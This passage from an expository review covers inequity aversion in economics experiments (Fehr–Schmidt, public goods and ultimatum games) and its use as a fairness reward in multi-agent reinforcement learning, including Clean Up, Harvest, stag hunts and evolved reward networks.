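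People's dislike of earning less than others can help cooperation if they can act on it. In experiments Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, players saw each other's contributions after each round and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. If players were purely self-interested, they would never pay, so the chance to punish would make no difference.

When players could punish one another, average contributions rose from 19% of the tokens to 58% in groups that changed every round. In groups that stayed together, about 80% of players contributed everything in the final round. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed and fell on those who had not.

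Players in stable groups might punish because they expect to benefit later, so in 2002 Fehr and Gächter ruled out this motive by testing 240 students who never met the same person twice. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Over six rounds, 84% of the students still punished someone at least once. In the last round with punishment, 39% contributed everything, while in the last round without it, 59% contributed nothing.

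Inequity aversion can account for this because punishing a free rider narrows the gap. Suppose it costs 0.2 tokens to take one token from the only free rider in a group of four, and nobody else punishes. The punisher loses 0.2 and falls 0.2 further behind the other two contributors, but gets 0.8 closer to the free rider. Punishing pays if

α × 0.8/3 > 0.2 + α × 0.4/3

which means α > 1.5. One person with an α this high and a β of at least 0.6 can keep the whole group contributing, because the threat is believable. Several people with lower values of α can do it together. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of random groups would include enough such people, if everyone with an α of at least 1 also has a β of 0.6. If α and β were instead unrelated, the same conditions would hold in only about 24% of groups.

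Some people also punish those who cooperate. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported public goods experiments in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution about as heavily as they punished free riders. With punishment available, contributions averaged 18 of 20 tokens in Boston but only 5.7 in Athens. Participants punished cooperators more where people disapproved less of tax evasion and similar behavior, and where the rule of law was weaker.

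The Fehr–Schmidt model does not adequately explain why free riders punish contributors. A free rider is already ahead of the contributors, so punishing one of them only makes sense for somebody who enjoys being further ahead. At the prices in these experiments, β would have to be −1.5 or lower. More likely, some participants were taking revenge for earlier punishment, which the model leaves out because it depends only on final payoffs.

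### Averages, totals and intentions

At about the same time, Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a similar model in which people compare their own payoff with the group's average. This model is simpler, but it gives contributors no reason to punish a free rider rather than another contributor. If three players contribute and one doesn't, each contributor is below the average, and taking a token from another contributor lowers the average just as much as taking one from the free rider.

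Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin questioned in 2002 whether people dislike inequality at all. In one of their games, a player chose between 400 points each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. About half chose the second option, giving up 25 points and ending up with half as much as the other person. No positive α, the weight that Fehr and Schmidt's model puts on being behind, allows this choice. Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least, and withdraw their goodwill from those who behave badly.

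Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a similar conclusion in 2004 by asking people to choose between allocations for three players. Concern for the total payoff, concern for the worst-off player and self-interest together explained most choices. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicted choices better than the Bolton–Ockenfels model, apparently because its predictions often favor the worst-off player too. Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that many of the participants studied economics or business, and that such students care more about the total payoff than other people do.

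These alternatives explain rejected ultimatum offers less well, since a rejection lowers the total and leaves the responder with nothing. Responders may want to punish the proposer for being unkind. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this by giving proposers two options, one of which was always to keep 8 points and offer 2. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the alternative was to keep all 10, only 9% did. The outcome of accepting was the same either way, so a model based only on outcomes predicts no difference in rejection rates.

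van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth’s ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, likewise note that people accept a 9–1 split more readily if chance produced it. Fehr and Schmidt had allowed for this. They suggested that α and β may partly reflect people's reactions to good and bad intentions, and cited an experiment by Sally Blount in which some responders rejected unequal offers even when a random device had made them. A dislike of inequality and a wish to punish unkindness probably both play a part. But if α includes both, its value should change when nobody is to blame for the inequality.

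### Do the parameters hold up?

If α and β describe stable traits, a person's values in one game should predict their behavior in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann tested this in 2011 by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. They estimated each person's α and β from the first two games and used them to predict behavior in the other two. The model predicted the group's overall behavior reasonably well, but was much less accurate for individuals. A distribution of α and β can therefore reproduce average behavior even if the values don't describe stable individual traits.

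Binmore and Shaked criticized the model more broadly in 2010. They argued that Fehr and Schmidt had overstated how well it predicted behavior and had chosen parameters and evidence too selectively. They also pointed out that where the model predicts market behavior well, the assumption of ordinary self-interest predicts it equally well. In a reply, Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge of selectivity and defended their original calculations as a first check of whether one model could fit several games. They had called this test "rather crude" in their 1999 paper.

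The criticism is partly justified for β. An equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt set it at 0.6, the minimum needed to contribute in the public goods game with punishment. At 0.55, the ultimatum predictions would be the same, but nobody would meet the conditions for enforcing cooperation. The 61% figure therefore depends on a value of β that the ultimatum data cannot determine.

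Researchers have since estimated the parameters many times. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles.

| | Average in the assumed 1999 distribution | 2022 meta-analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (being behind) | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| β (being ahead) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The average β is almost the same as in 1999, while the average α is little more than half its 1999 value. Both averages are clearly above zero, even after correcting for publication bias. But the estimates vary widely, and about 40% of those for α are zero or negative. In studies that estimated both parameters, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, although the original model assumes it always is.

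Someone with the average values would reject ultimatum offers below about 24% and would not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above, since their β of 0.33 is less than the 0.4 needed. Cooperation in this model therefore depends on people whose β is well above average. Nunnari and Pozzi also found that α was higher in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where one person picks an allocation, as we would expect if α partly measures a wish to retaliate. This difference makes it risky to apply a value of α from one setting to another, as designers do when they put the formula into learning agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, for example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, far from the human averages.

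### Children in seven societies

In an experiment published in 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues studied how the two aversions develop. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject an allocation of treats, and if that child rejected it, neither child got any. The allocation sometimes favored the child who was deciding and sometimes the other.

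In all seven societies, children came to reject allocations that left them with less, usually by middle childhood. Rejecting allocations that gave them more began later, and the researchers found it only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. Children elsewhere may start doing so after 15, or may show an aversion to having more in other ways, such as sharing their treats afterwards.

Even the aversion to being behind, the more widespread of the two, may be specific to humans. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled experiments in which animals could accept or refuse food while a partner got something better, and found no sign that the comparison with the partner affected their choices. Among humans, where a child grows up seems to affect the aversion to being ahead more than the aversion to being behind. The aversion to being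 ahead is also what makes people return cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so societies may differ more in how willingly their members cooperate than in how strongly they object to being treated unfairly.

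## Fairness in learning agents, 2002 to 2018

A learning agent needs a single number as its reward, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula turns a list of payoffs into one number for each player, so computer scientists could adopt it almost unchanged. Some wanted agents that share work or resources well, while others wanted a model of how people cooperate. A result can be useful for the first aim without explaining much about how people cooperate.

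### The first fair agents

Some economists call a player with Fehr–Schmidt preferences *Homo egualis*, in contrast to the selfish *Homo economicus*. Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé borrowed the idea in *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing* (2003) for agents that send computing jobs to shared processors. They had presented the work at a workshop in January 2002.

In an invented example, two agents can each use a fast or a slow processor, and a processor stalls if both choose it. In each of the two stable outcomes, one agent uses the fast processor and the other uses the slow one. Agents that learn selfishly settle on one of these outcomes, so the same agent always gets the slow processor. Verbeeck and colleagues instead had their agents switch between the stable outcomes. The agents occasionally told each other how well they were doing, which let them even out their rewards.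 When the jobs were small, they learned a good division of the work without communicating.

The formula only inspired these agents, but *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) put it directly into the reward, usually with α (aversion to being behind) set to 0.6 and β (aversion to being ahead) set to 0.3. Each agent kept a bell curve of possible demands. In every round it tried the demand in the middle of the curve and another drawn at random, then shifted the curve toward whichever brought more utility.

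The table shows what proposers learned in an ultimatum game over 100 units. The responder did not learn and rejected any offer that gave it negative utility.

| Proposer's β | Can the responder reject? | Predicted offer | Average learned offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27.3 | 27.7 |

Learning was harder when two agents made demands at the same time and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. An agent's utility rises with its demand until the deal fails, then drops to zero. An agent that demands too much gets zero for both of its trial demands, so it cannot tell whether to raise or lower its demand. At first the agents never sustained a workable division. De Jong and colleagues then changed the learning rule to favor the lower demand when both trials earned zero, and the agents settled on about 48 each.

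De Jong and colleagues describe these solutions as human, but people's behavior enters the experiment only through the formula, so the results show that simple agents can find what the formula predicts. The human proposers in the experiments they cite offered about 40% on average, well above 27.7%. The practical case for fair agents does not depend on agents matching human behavior. De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls point out in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* that agents regularly face social dilemmas when they share resources, and that people usually handle such dilemmas with little difficulty.

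### From curiosity to sharing food

The idea of an intrinsic reward entered machine learning separately, through work on curiosity that Jürgen Schmidhuber began around 1990. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent received an intrinsic reward whenever it caused a change in light or sound that it had not expected:

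intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − predicted probability of the change)

Here τ is a constant. If the agent gave the light a 20% chance of coming on, it received a reward of 0.8τ when the light did. Once it predicted the light with 95% confidence, the reward was only 0.05τ, so it tried something else. In this way it built up from simple skills to harder ones. The hardest was making the monkey cry out, which took 14 actions and required music, darkness and a ringing bell.

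*Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to social motives. Two agents lived in a small world with limited food. Each earned 1 point when full and lost 0.15 points per step while hungry. The first scenario had only one food source, and the agent that had just eaten restarted closer to it, so one agent could easily starve the other.

The researchers added two social rewards for the agent that had eaten last. The first applied when the other agent was at the food and trying to eat. It rewarded the agent for holding back and penalized it for eating. The second worked the same way whether or not the other agent was there. The researchers compared the first to approval from others and the second to an agent's own standards. A computer search then found the weights for all three rewards that gave the pair the highest combined score.

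| Scenario | Score with food rewards only | Score with social rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One food source | −4,030 | 2,356 |
| Two food sources | 13,629 | 13,970 |
| One food source, and one agent wins every contest | 442 | 8,019 |

The researchers had written "let the other one eat" into the reward, so the agents did not discover sharing by themselves. The search does show when such a reward helps. With two food sources, it gave the agent's own standards no weight. But the search maximized the pair's combined total, so the third row does not show that the stronger agent gained from its new motive.

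### What "intrinsic" came to mean

The playroom agent's reward and the food-sharing agent's reward are both called "intrinsic", but only the first resembles what psychologists mean by the word. The playroom agent was rewarded for surprises whether or not they were useful, while the food-sharing agent was rewarded for a particular result that its designers wanted.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against using "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". A child's wish for a good job comes from inside the child, but it is an extrinsic motive for doing homework. Oudeyer and Kaplan count a motive as intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information, as surprise does, regardless of what the information is about. A fairness reward is not intrinsic in this sense because it depends on knowing which numbers are rewards and who received them.

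It also fails Ryan and Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation, because it rewards an outcome, not an activity. An agent penalised for being ahead may clean the river in Clean Up so that others can eat more apples, but it would stop cleaning if it found an easier way to even out the rewards. This is closer to cleaning a park to avoid shame, which psychologists class as an extrinsic motive.

Mathematically, a fairness reward is a form of shaping, but some researchers use that word more narrowly, for changes to the reward that leave the best policy as it was. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which changes are sure to do this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Apart from rescaling all rewards, the only safe addition is a bonus of the form

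bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ gives every state a value and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is higher near the river. The agent then gains a bonus for approaching the river and loses it again for walking away. This may help it find the river sooner, but it cannot solve the social dilemma. If free riding was an agent's best response to the others before, it still is. A fairness reward has to change the best policy in order to work, and Sequeira and colleagues accordingly do not count their social rewards as shaping.

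Adding a fairness reward to the points for apples also assumes that neither motive changes the strength of the other, although experiments with people often show that an incentive weakens a social motive. An agent's β, its dislike of being ahead, stays the same however much an apple is worth. If a designer started rewarding agents for cleaning, β would not fade as the Haifa parents' sense of obligation apparently did. This is convenient for a designer who only wants agents to cooperate, but it is a flaw in a model of people.

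Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in a later paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defend the wider use of the word "intrinsic". They point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, and that even the reward from food depends on how hungry the animal is. They conclude that there is no sharp computational distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Rewarded behavior can contribute to survival and reproduction directly, as eating does, or indirectly, as play does.

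On this view, evolution could have given people a dislike of unfairness just as it gave them a taste for sugar, and the added term models that mechanism. Hughes and colleagues also interpreted such terms this way in 2025. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it means that support for a fairness reward has to come from the economic games, or from agents that turn out to behave like people, and not from Deci's puzzle experiments or Lepper's marker experiments, which did not study fairness.

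### Learning how to cooperate

In de Jong and colleagues' games, an agent chose only a single number. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that real dilemmas are harder because people have to learn how to cooperate while deciding whether to do so.

Their definition starts from the four payoffs of a two-player game. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if:

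- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, meets all of these conditions and involves both greed and fear.

No single action in a simulated world amounts to cooperating, so the researchers classified whole policies by how the agents behaved. For example, they could count agents that rarely attacked as cooperators and those that attacked often as defectors, leaving out any in between. They then let the policies play against each other and used the average returns as the payoffs R, P, S and T. If these satisfy the conditions from at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

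Leibo and colleagues built two such games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player who is hit twice is removed for a while, which leaves all the apples to the other. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. Each agent was trained to maximise only its own reward. In Gathering, the agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce, and in Wolfpack they hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger.

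Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff table may not distinguish them. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Defecting in Gathering means aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating is the harder skill, because agents must learn to hunt as a pair rather than alone. Larger networks made the harder skill in each game easier to learn. A designer may therefore be able to encourage cooperation by making it easier to learn, even if the payoffs stay the same.

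### Schelling diagrams

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with five players. Hughes and colleagues used Schelling diagrams instead in their 2018 study. Such a diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows what one player would get by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. For the public goods game from the first section, where each of four players contributes either 20 tokens or nothing, the values are:

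| Others who contribute | You contribute | You don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

These payoffs meet the conditions for a dilemma. Everyone gets 32 if all contribute, which is better than the 20 they get if nobody does and the 8 that a lone contributor gets. Fear is present because 20 is more than 8 when nobody else contributes (first row), and greed is present because 44 is more than 32 when everyone else does (last row).

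Hughes and colleagues studied *intertemporal* dilemmas, in which defecting is best in the short run but the harm appears later. They tested their agents in two such games, Clean Up and Harvest.

### The rules of Clean Up and Harvest

Five agents play each game on a grid, and each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares. An apple is worth 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam that fines another agent. For each hit, the agent that fired loses 1 point and the target loses 50, so the group loses the value of 51 apples.

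In Clean Up, new waste appears in the river with a probability of 50% at each step until it covers 40% of the river. The probability that apples grow falls linearly from 0.125 when the river is clean to zero when waste covers 40% of it. (The paper's appendix multiplies 0.125 by the level of waste, but this must be backwards, because apples would then grow faster in a dirtier river.) Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so agents can't eat until at least one of them cleans the river.

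Harvest has no river. A picked apple may grow back, but its chance of doing so depends on how many other apples are within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

In Harvest, an agent does best in the short run by picking every apple it can reach, but if it takes the last one in a patch, that patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents therefore cooperate by holding back, rather than by doing some work as they do in Clean Up.

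To show that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to produce cooperators and defectors artificially. In Clean Up, they made free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. In Harvest, they made cooperators by stopping some agents from picking apples where few were left. They then trained the agents and drew the Schelling diagrams from what each type earned. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to check a newer collection of sequential social dilemmas.

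### Fairness over many steps

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but agents in Harvest collect apples at different times. Suppose two agents take turns, each eating an apple every other step. If the formula compared only the current step's rewards, each agent would be penalised for being one apple ahead whenever it ate. An agent would get the same penalty for being ahead if it ate just as often and its partner never ate.

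Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a *trace*, a running total of its rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.95, the two agents that take turns have traces of about 10, and the gap between them is about half an apple. When one agent eats and the other starves, the gap is about 10.

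The agent's total reward, which Hughes and colleagues call the subjective reward, applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula to these traces:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The published version misprints the last term, leaving out the agent's own trace, but the text makes clear that the term should penalize an agent for being ahead. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

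For example, suppose an agent has a trace of 10 and the other four have traces of 2. It is ahead of each of them by 8, so with a β of 0.05 it loses

0.05/4 × (8 + 8 + 8 + 8) = 0.4

at this step. Eating another apple would still bring in 1 point now. But the agent keeps paying until its trace fades or the others catch up.

An agent with a trace of 2 and an α of 5 is behind only the leader, so it loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points at this step. Fining the leader brings the leader's trace down from 10 to about −40 and takes 1 point from the agent's own reward. This lowers the agent's trace to about 1, slightly behind the other three, but its penalty still falls from 10 points to about 4. It therefore has a strong reason to police the leader.

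A β of 0.05 looks tiny next to the human average of 0.33, but the two numbers are not comparable. If an agent earns a steady reward of r per step, its trace grows until the amount that fades equals the amount that comes in:

e = γλ × e + r

e = r / (1 − γλ)

A steady lead over the others is multiplied by the same factor, so each weight has 1/(1 − γλ) times the effect it would have if the formula compared earnings per step.

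| γλ | Trace when r = 1 | A β of 0.05 acts like | An α of 5 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |

Hughes and colleagues do not report λ, so the exact weight is unknown. But if γλ is above 0.85, their agents disliked being ahead more than the average person does.

The agents learned with A3C, an algorithm in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. Each agent learned separately, but at every step it could see every other agent's reward trace, which is more exact information about others' earnings than people usually have.

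As a first check, the researchers built simple versions of the dictator game in which two agents sat in separate rooms with apples and could press a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed a button that gave apples to the other agent, even from their own supply. Agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples. These results all follow from the formula, so the test mainly shows that agents can learn to act on it.

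### Different aversions for different games

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Clean Up, a dislike of being ahead led agents to cooperate. When all five agents in a group had this aversion, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more apples than selfish agents did, without needing fines. But agents cooperated only when most of the group shared the aversion. A dislike of being behind did not help.

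In Harvest, by contrast, the group did only slightly better than selfish agents when all five agents disliked being ahead. A dislike of being behind helped much more, even if only one of the five had it. That agent fined others for taking too much, and they learned to take less, but the fines used up much of what the group gained in apples. Hughes and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people punish free riders and the cost of punishment reduces the benefits of cooperation.

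The difference comes from the behaviour each penalty encourages. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead soon discovers by trial and error that it can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because more apples then grow for the others. An agent that is behind may fine another for eating, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, holding back may or may not help the others, depending on where the apples are, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor guide, whereas a fine arrives just when an agent has taken too much.

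The timing of the intrinsic reward seems to be essential. In *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, a related version of the study, Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) stress that free riding harms the group only after a long delay. A learning agent has trouble connecting an apple it ate long ago with an empty orchard now. An unfair lead shows up immediately, so it can serve as an early warning. To test this explanation, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward, and its benefit disappeared in both games. This is good evidence that inequity aversion helped by making the dilemma easier to learn, as well as by changing the agents' preferences.

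### An argument from short-term payoffs

The appendix to the 2018 paper offers a mathematical explanation for why each aversion suits a different game. It considers only the short run, in which a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d, no matter how many others cooperate. Let p be the share of agents that cooperate in a large group.

A defector is ahead of the cooperators by d − c. If it dislikes being ahead, its utility is

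d − β × (d − c) × p

Cooperators are not ahead of anyone and still get c. Cooperating is therefore better when

β × p > 1

According to the appendix, the weight β only has to be positive, but cooperating can never be the better choice unless β is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values for people, though in the learning agents the traces can push the effective weight above 1. If the effective weight is 2, cooperating is better once more than half of the group cooperates. This fits the finding that most agents in Clean Up had to be averse to inequity.

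A dislike of being behind works through fines. Cooperators fall behind by (d − c) × (1 − p) on average, which bothers them but also leads them to fine defectors. Suppose this costs a cooperator v and a defector a larger amount, w, for each point by which cooperators are behind. Cooperating is then better when

(w − v) × (1 − p) > 1

If w − v is 5, this holds as long as fewer than 80% of the group cooperate. So fines have the most effect when hardly anyone cooperates, while a dislike of being ahead only has an effect when many do.

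According to Hughes and colleagues, several agents in Clean Up cooperate from the start, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to pick apples as fast as possible. Each aversion would then work in the game where its condition holds early in training. The argument fits the results well, but they come from only two games. It also assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. The researchers suggest this might happen because avoiding the agent that hands out fines may mean eating less, and because agents that fine others may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation.

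### Limits and objections

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit. A selfish agent can eat while they clean, so nearly the whole group needs to share this dislike.

Their agents also react to past events without predicting future ones, which can be a problem in environments where chance plays a large part. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) likewise describes inequity-averse agents as backward-looking. Looking ahead does not necessarily solve this, since a forward-looking version earned nothing in Clean Up in one 2026 retest, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*.

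The designer also has to decide how many agents get each kind of inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues warn that this choice matters most when some agents are in a better position than others. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a test in a version of Harvest where two of the four agents start near the apples and two start farther away. Inequity-averse agents did poorly and learned only a little.

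In a review published by the conference, one reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues recommended acceptance but asked what the research was for. The reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent, as in robot soccer, would not reward them all for the group's total. If the designer controls only some of the agents, the reviewer argued, giving them a dislike of being ahead invites exploitation. If the aim is to study how such motives evolve, the reviewer thought the paper should compare what each type of agent earns in a mixed group.

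The published paper by Hughes and colleagues gives three reasons not to reward each agent with the group's total. Some agents become lazy because they are rewarded even when they do nothing useful, and this gets worse in larger groups. Agents trained this way also adapt too closely to their particular partners. Most importantly, Hughes and colleagues wanted to explain how cooperation can arise among individuals with their own interests, and using a shared reward would assume that cooperation from the start.

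Another reviewer complained that the paper had no theoretical results and that its experiments looked like "cherry-picking", because they covered only selected games and settings. This reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply, but still did not see why the short-term payoffs should follow straight lines. The objection about selected games is more serious, because each aversion worked well in only one of the two games, so a designer facing a third game would not know in advance which to use.

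Agents that dislike being ahead help the group, but a selfish agent among them may earn more, and natural selection would then favor the selfish one. Hughes and colleagues set the aversion by hand and left the question of whether it could evolve to later work.

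## Altruism, reciprocity and social influence in learning agents, 2017 to 2019

An inequity-averse agent compares its own reward with everyone else's. A simpler way to make an agent value others' rewards is to add a share of them to its own, as in the formula for social value orientation. Researchers tested this idea between 2017 and 2019. They also tested letting the weight on others' rewards evolve, building agents that reciprocate helpful behaviour, and rewarding agents for influencing each other.

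### Caring about a partner in the stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

With a w of 0 the agent is selfish, and with a w of 0.5 both rewards count equally. They tested such agents in the stag hunt, where two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which either can do alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the payoff for hunting alone, which is −2 in this example:

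| | Your partner hunts | Your partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt** | 2 for each | −2 for you, 1 for your partner |
| **You forage** | 1 for you, −2 for your partner | 1 for each |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by letting a cooperative partner down, since hunting is the best reply to a hunter. The risk is that the partner stays away. If p is the probability that the partner hunts, a selfish player should hunt when

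2p − 2(1 − p) > 1, so p > 3/4

For a player with a w of 0.5, hunting alone and leaving the partner to hunt alone are equally bad, because both are worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. This player should hunt when

2p − 0.5(1 − p) > −0.5p + (1 − p), so p > 3/8

The lower threshold makes the good outcome easier to reach by learning. Suppose each agent starts with a guess about p and raises it whenever its partner hunts. If both guesses start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt, see each other hunting and keep doing so. If both start below, the agents settle on foraging. If only one starts above, the result depends on how fast each agent learns. The table shows how often each case occurs if the first guesses are random numbers between 0 and 1.

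| | Both start by hunting | Both start by foraging | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One has a w of 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both have a w of 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's w always enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to hunting. In their simulations of this game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. So a designer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's earnings, may still do well to make it prosocial. This partly answers the reviewer of the inequity aversion paper who thought that giving a social motive to only some agents invites exploitation. But Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfishness is better when the partner doesn't adapt.

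One prosocial agent also had less effect in larger groups. When five agents played in a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt, but a single prosocial agent made little difference when every agent played with every other. In another game, where the success of a joint project depended on the agent that made the least effort, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

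The agents also had to discover the good outcome. In a version on a small grid, the stag moved toward the nearest agent, and the pair caught it only if both stepped on it at once. Early in training, the agent being chased usually met the stag alone, lost points and learned to keep away. Having one prosocial agent therefore helped little. As in Gathering and Wolfpack, the outcome depended on how hard the cooperative behavior was to learn as well as how much reward it brought.

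A weight on others' rewards can also produce very unequal results. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) trained agents in Clean Up and Harvest on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. The best multiple was 0.85, and groups trained with it earned more than selfish ones. But in every Clean Up group with a collective return above 20, at least one of the five members earned nothing. An agent that values others' apples almost as much as its own has little reason to stop cleaning and eat.

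### Letting the weights evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved the social weights instead of setting them by hand. On a fast time scale, each agent learns from apples and fines plus an intrinsic reward, whose formula stays fixed. On a slower one, the program replaces low-scoring formulas with slightly altered copies of high-scoring ones.

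Each formula is a neural network, called a reward network, with 14 adjustable parameters. It takes one number for each of the five players and produces an intrinsic reward. In the backward-looking version, each player's number is a total of its recent rewards in which older rewards count for less, like the traces that Hughes and colleagues used. In the forward-looking version, it is the player's own estimate of its future reward.

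At first, every agent had its own reward network, and the program drew five agents at random for each game. A network's score was the reward its agent earned from the game itself. In Clean Up, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which had a collective return of about zero. In Harvest, these agents did only moderately better than those without one.

Altruism fails to spread under these conditions because a free rider earns more than the contributors in its group. A formula that makes an agent contribute therefore loses to one that doesn't, even though groups of contributors earn more in total.

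Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. One was to rank agents by how cooperative they had recently been and group similar agents, so that cooperators mostly played with other cooperators. This worked very well, but only if the agents also had reward networks. It also requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which the researchers supplied, for instance by counting how often an agent had cleaned.

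The other way was to give all five players in a game the same reward network. The program still drew the players at random and scored each agent's policy by what that agent earned, but it scored the shared network by what the whole group earned. With the backward-looking version, these groups did about as well as the sorted groups and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues.

In both successful arrangements, some of the benefit of helping others returned to the formula that encouraged it, either because the agent using the formula met other helpers or because the formula's score included everyone's earnings. This agrees with biological theory, but it doesn't show that altruism would evolve among these agents without such arrangements. The researchers scored the shared network on the group's total earnings, which put the common goal into the selection process instead of into each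 agent's reward.

The forward-looking version was less stable and usually earned less reward, probably because agents have to learn to predict their own rewards before others can use those predictions. Both versions assume that agents have perfect information about each other's past or expected rewards.

The evolved formulas differed between the games. In Clean Up, it was apparently enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the formula had two strong parts with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from taking too many apples. Hughes and colleagues had also needed a different aversion for each game. If a third game needs another motive, evolution could find it without the designer having to guess.

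### Agents that match each other's niceness

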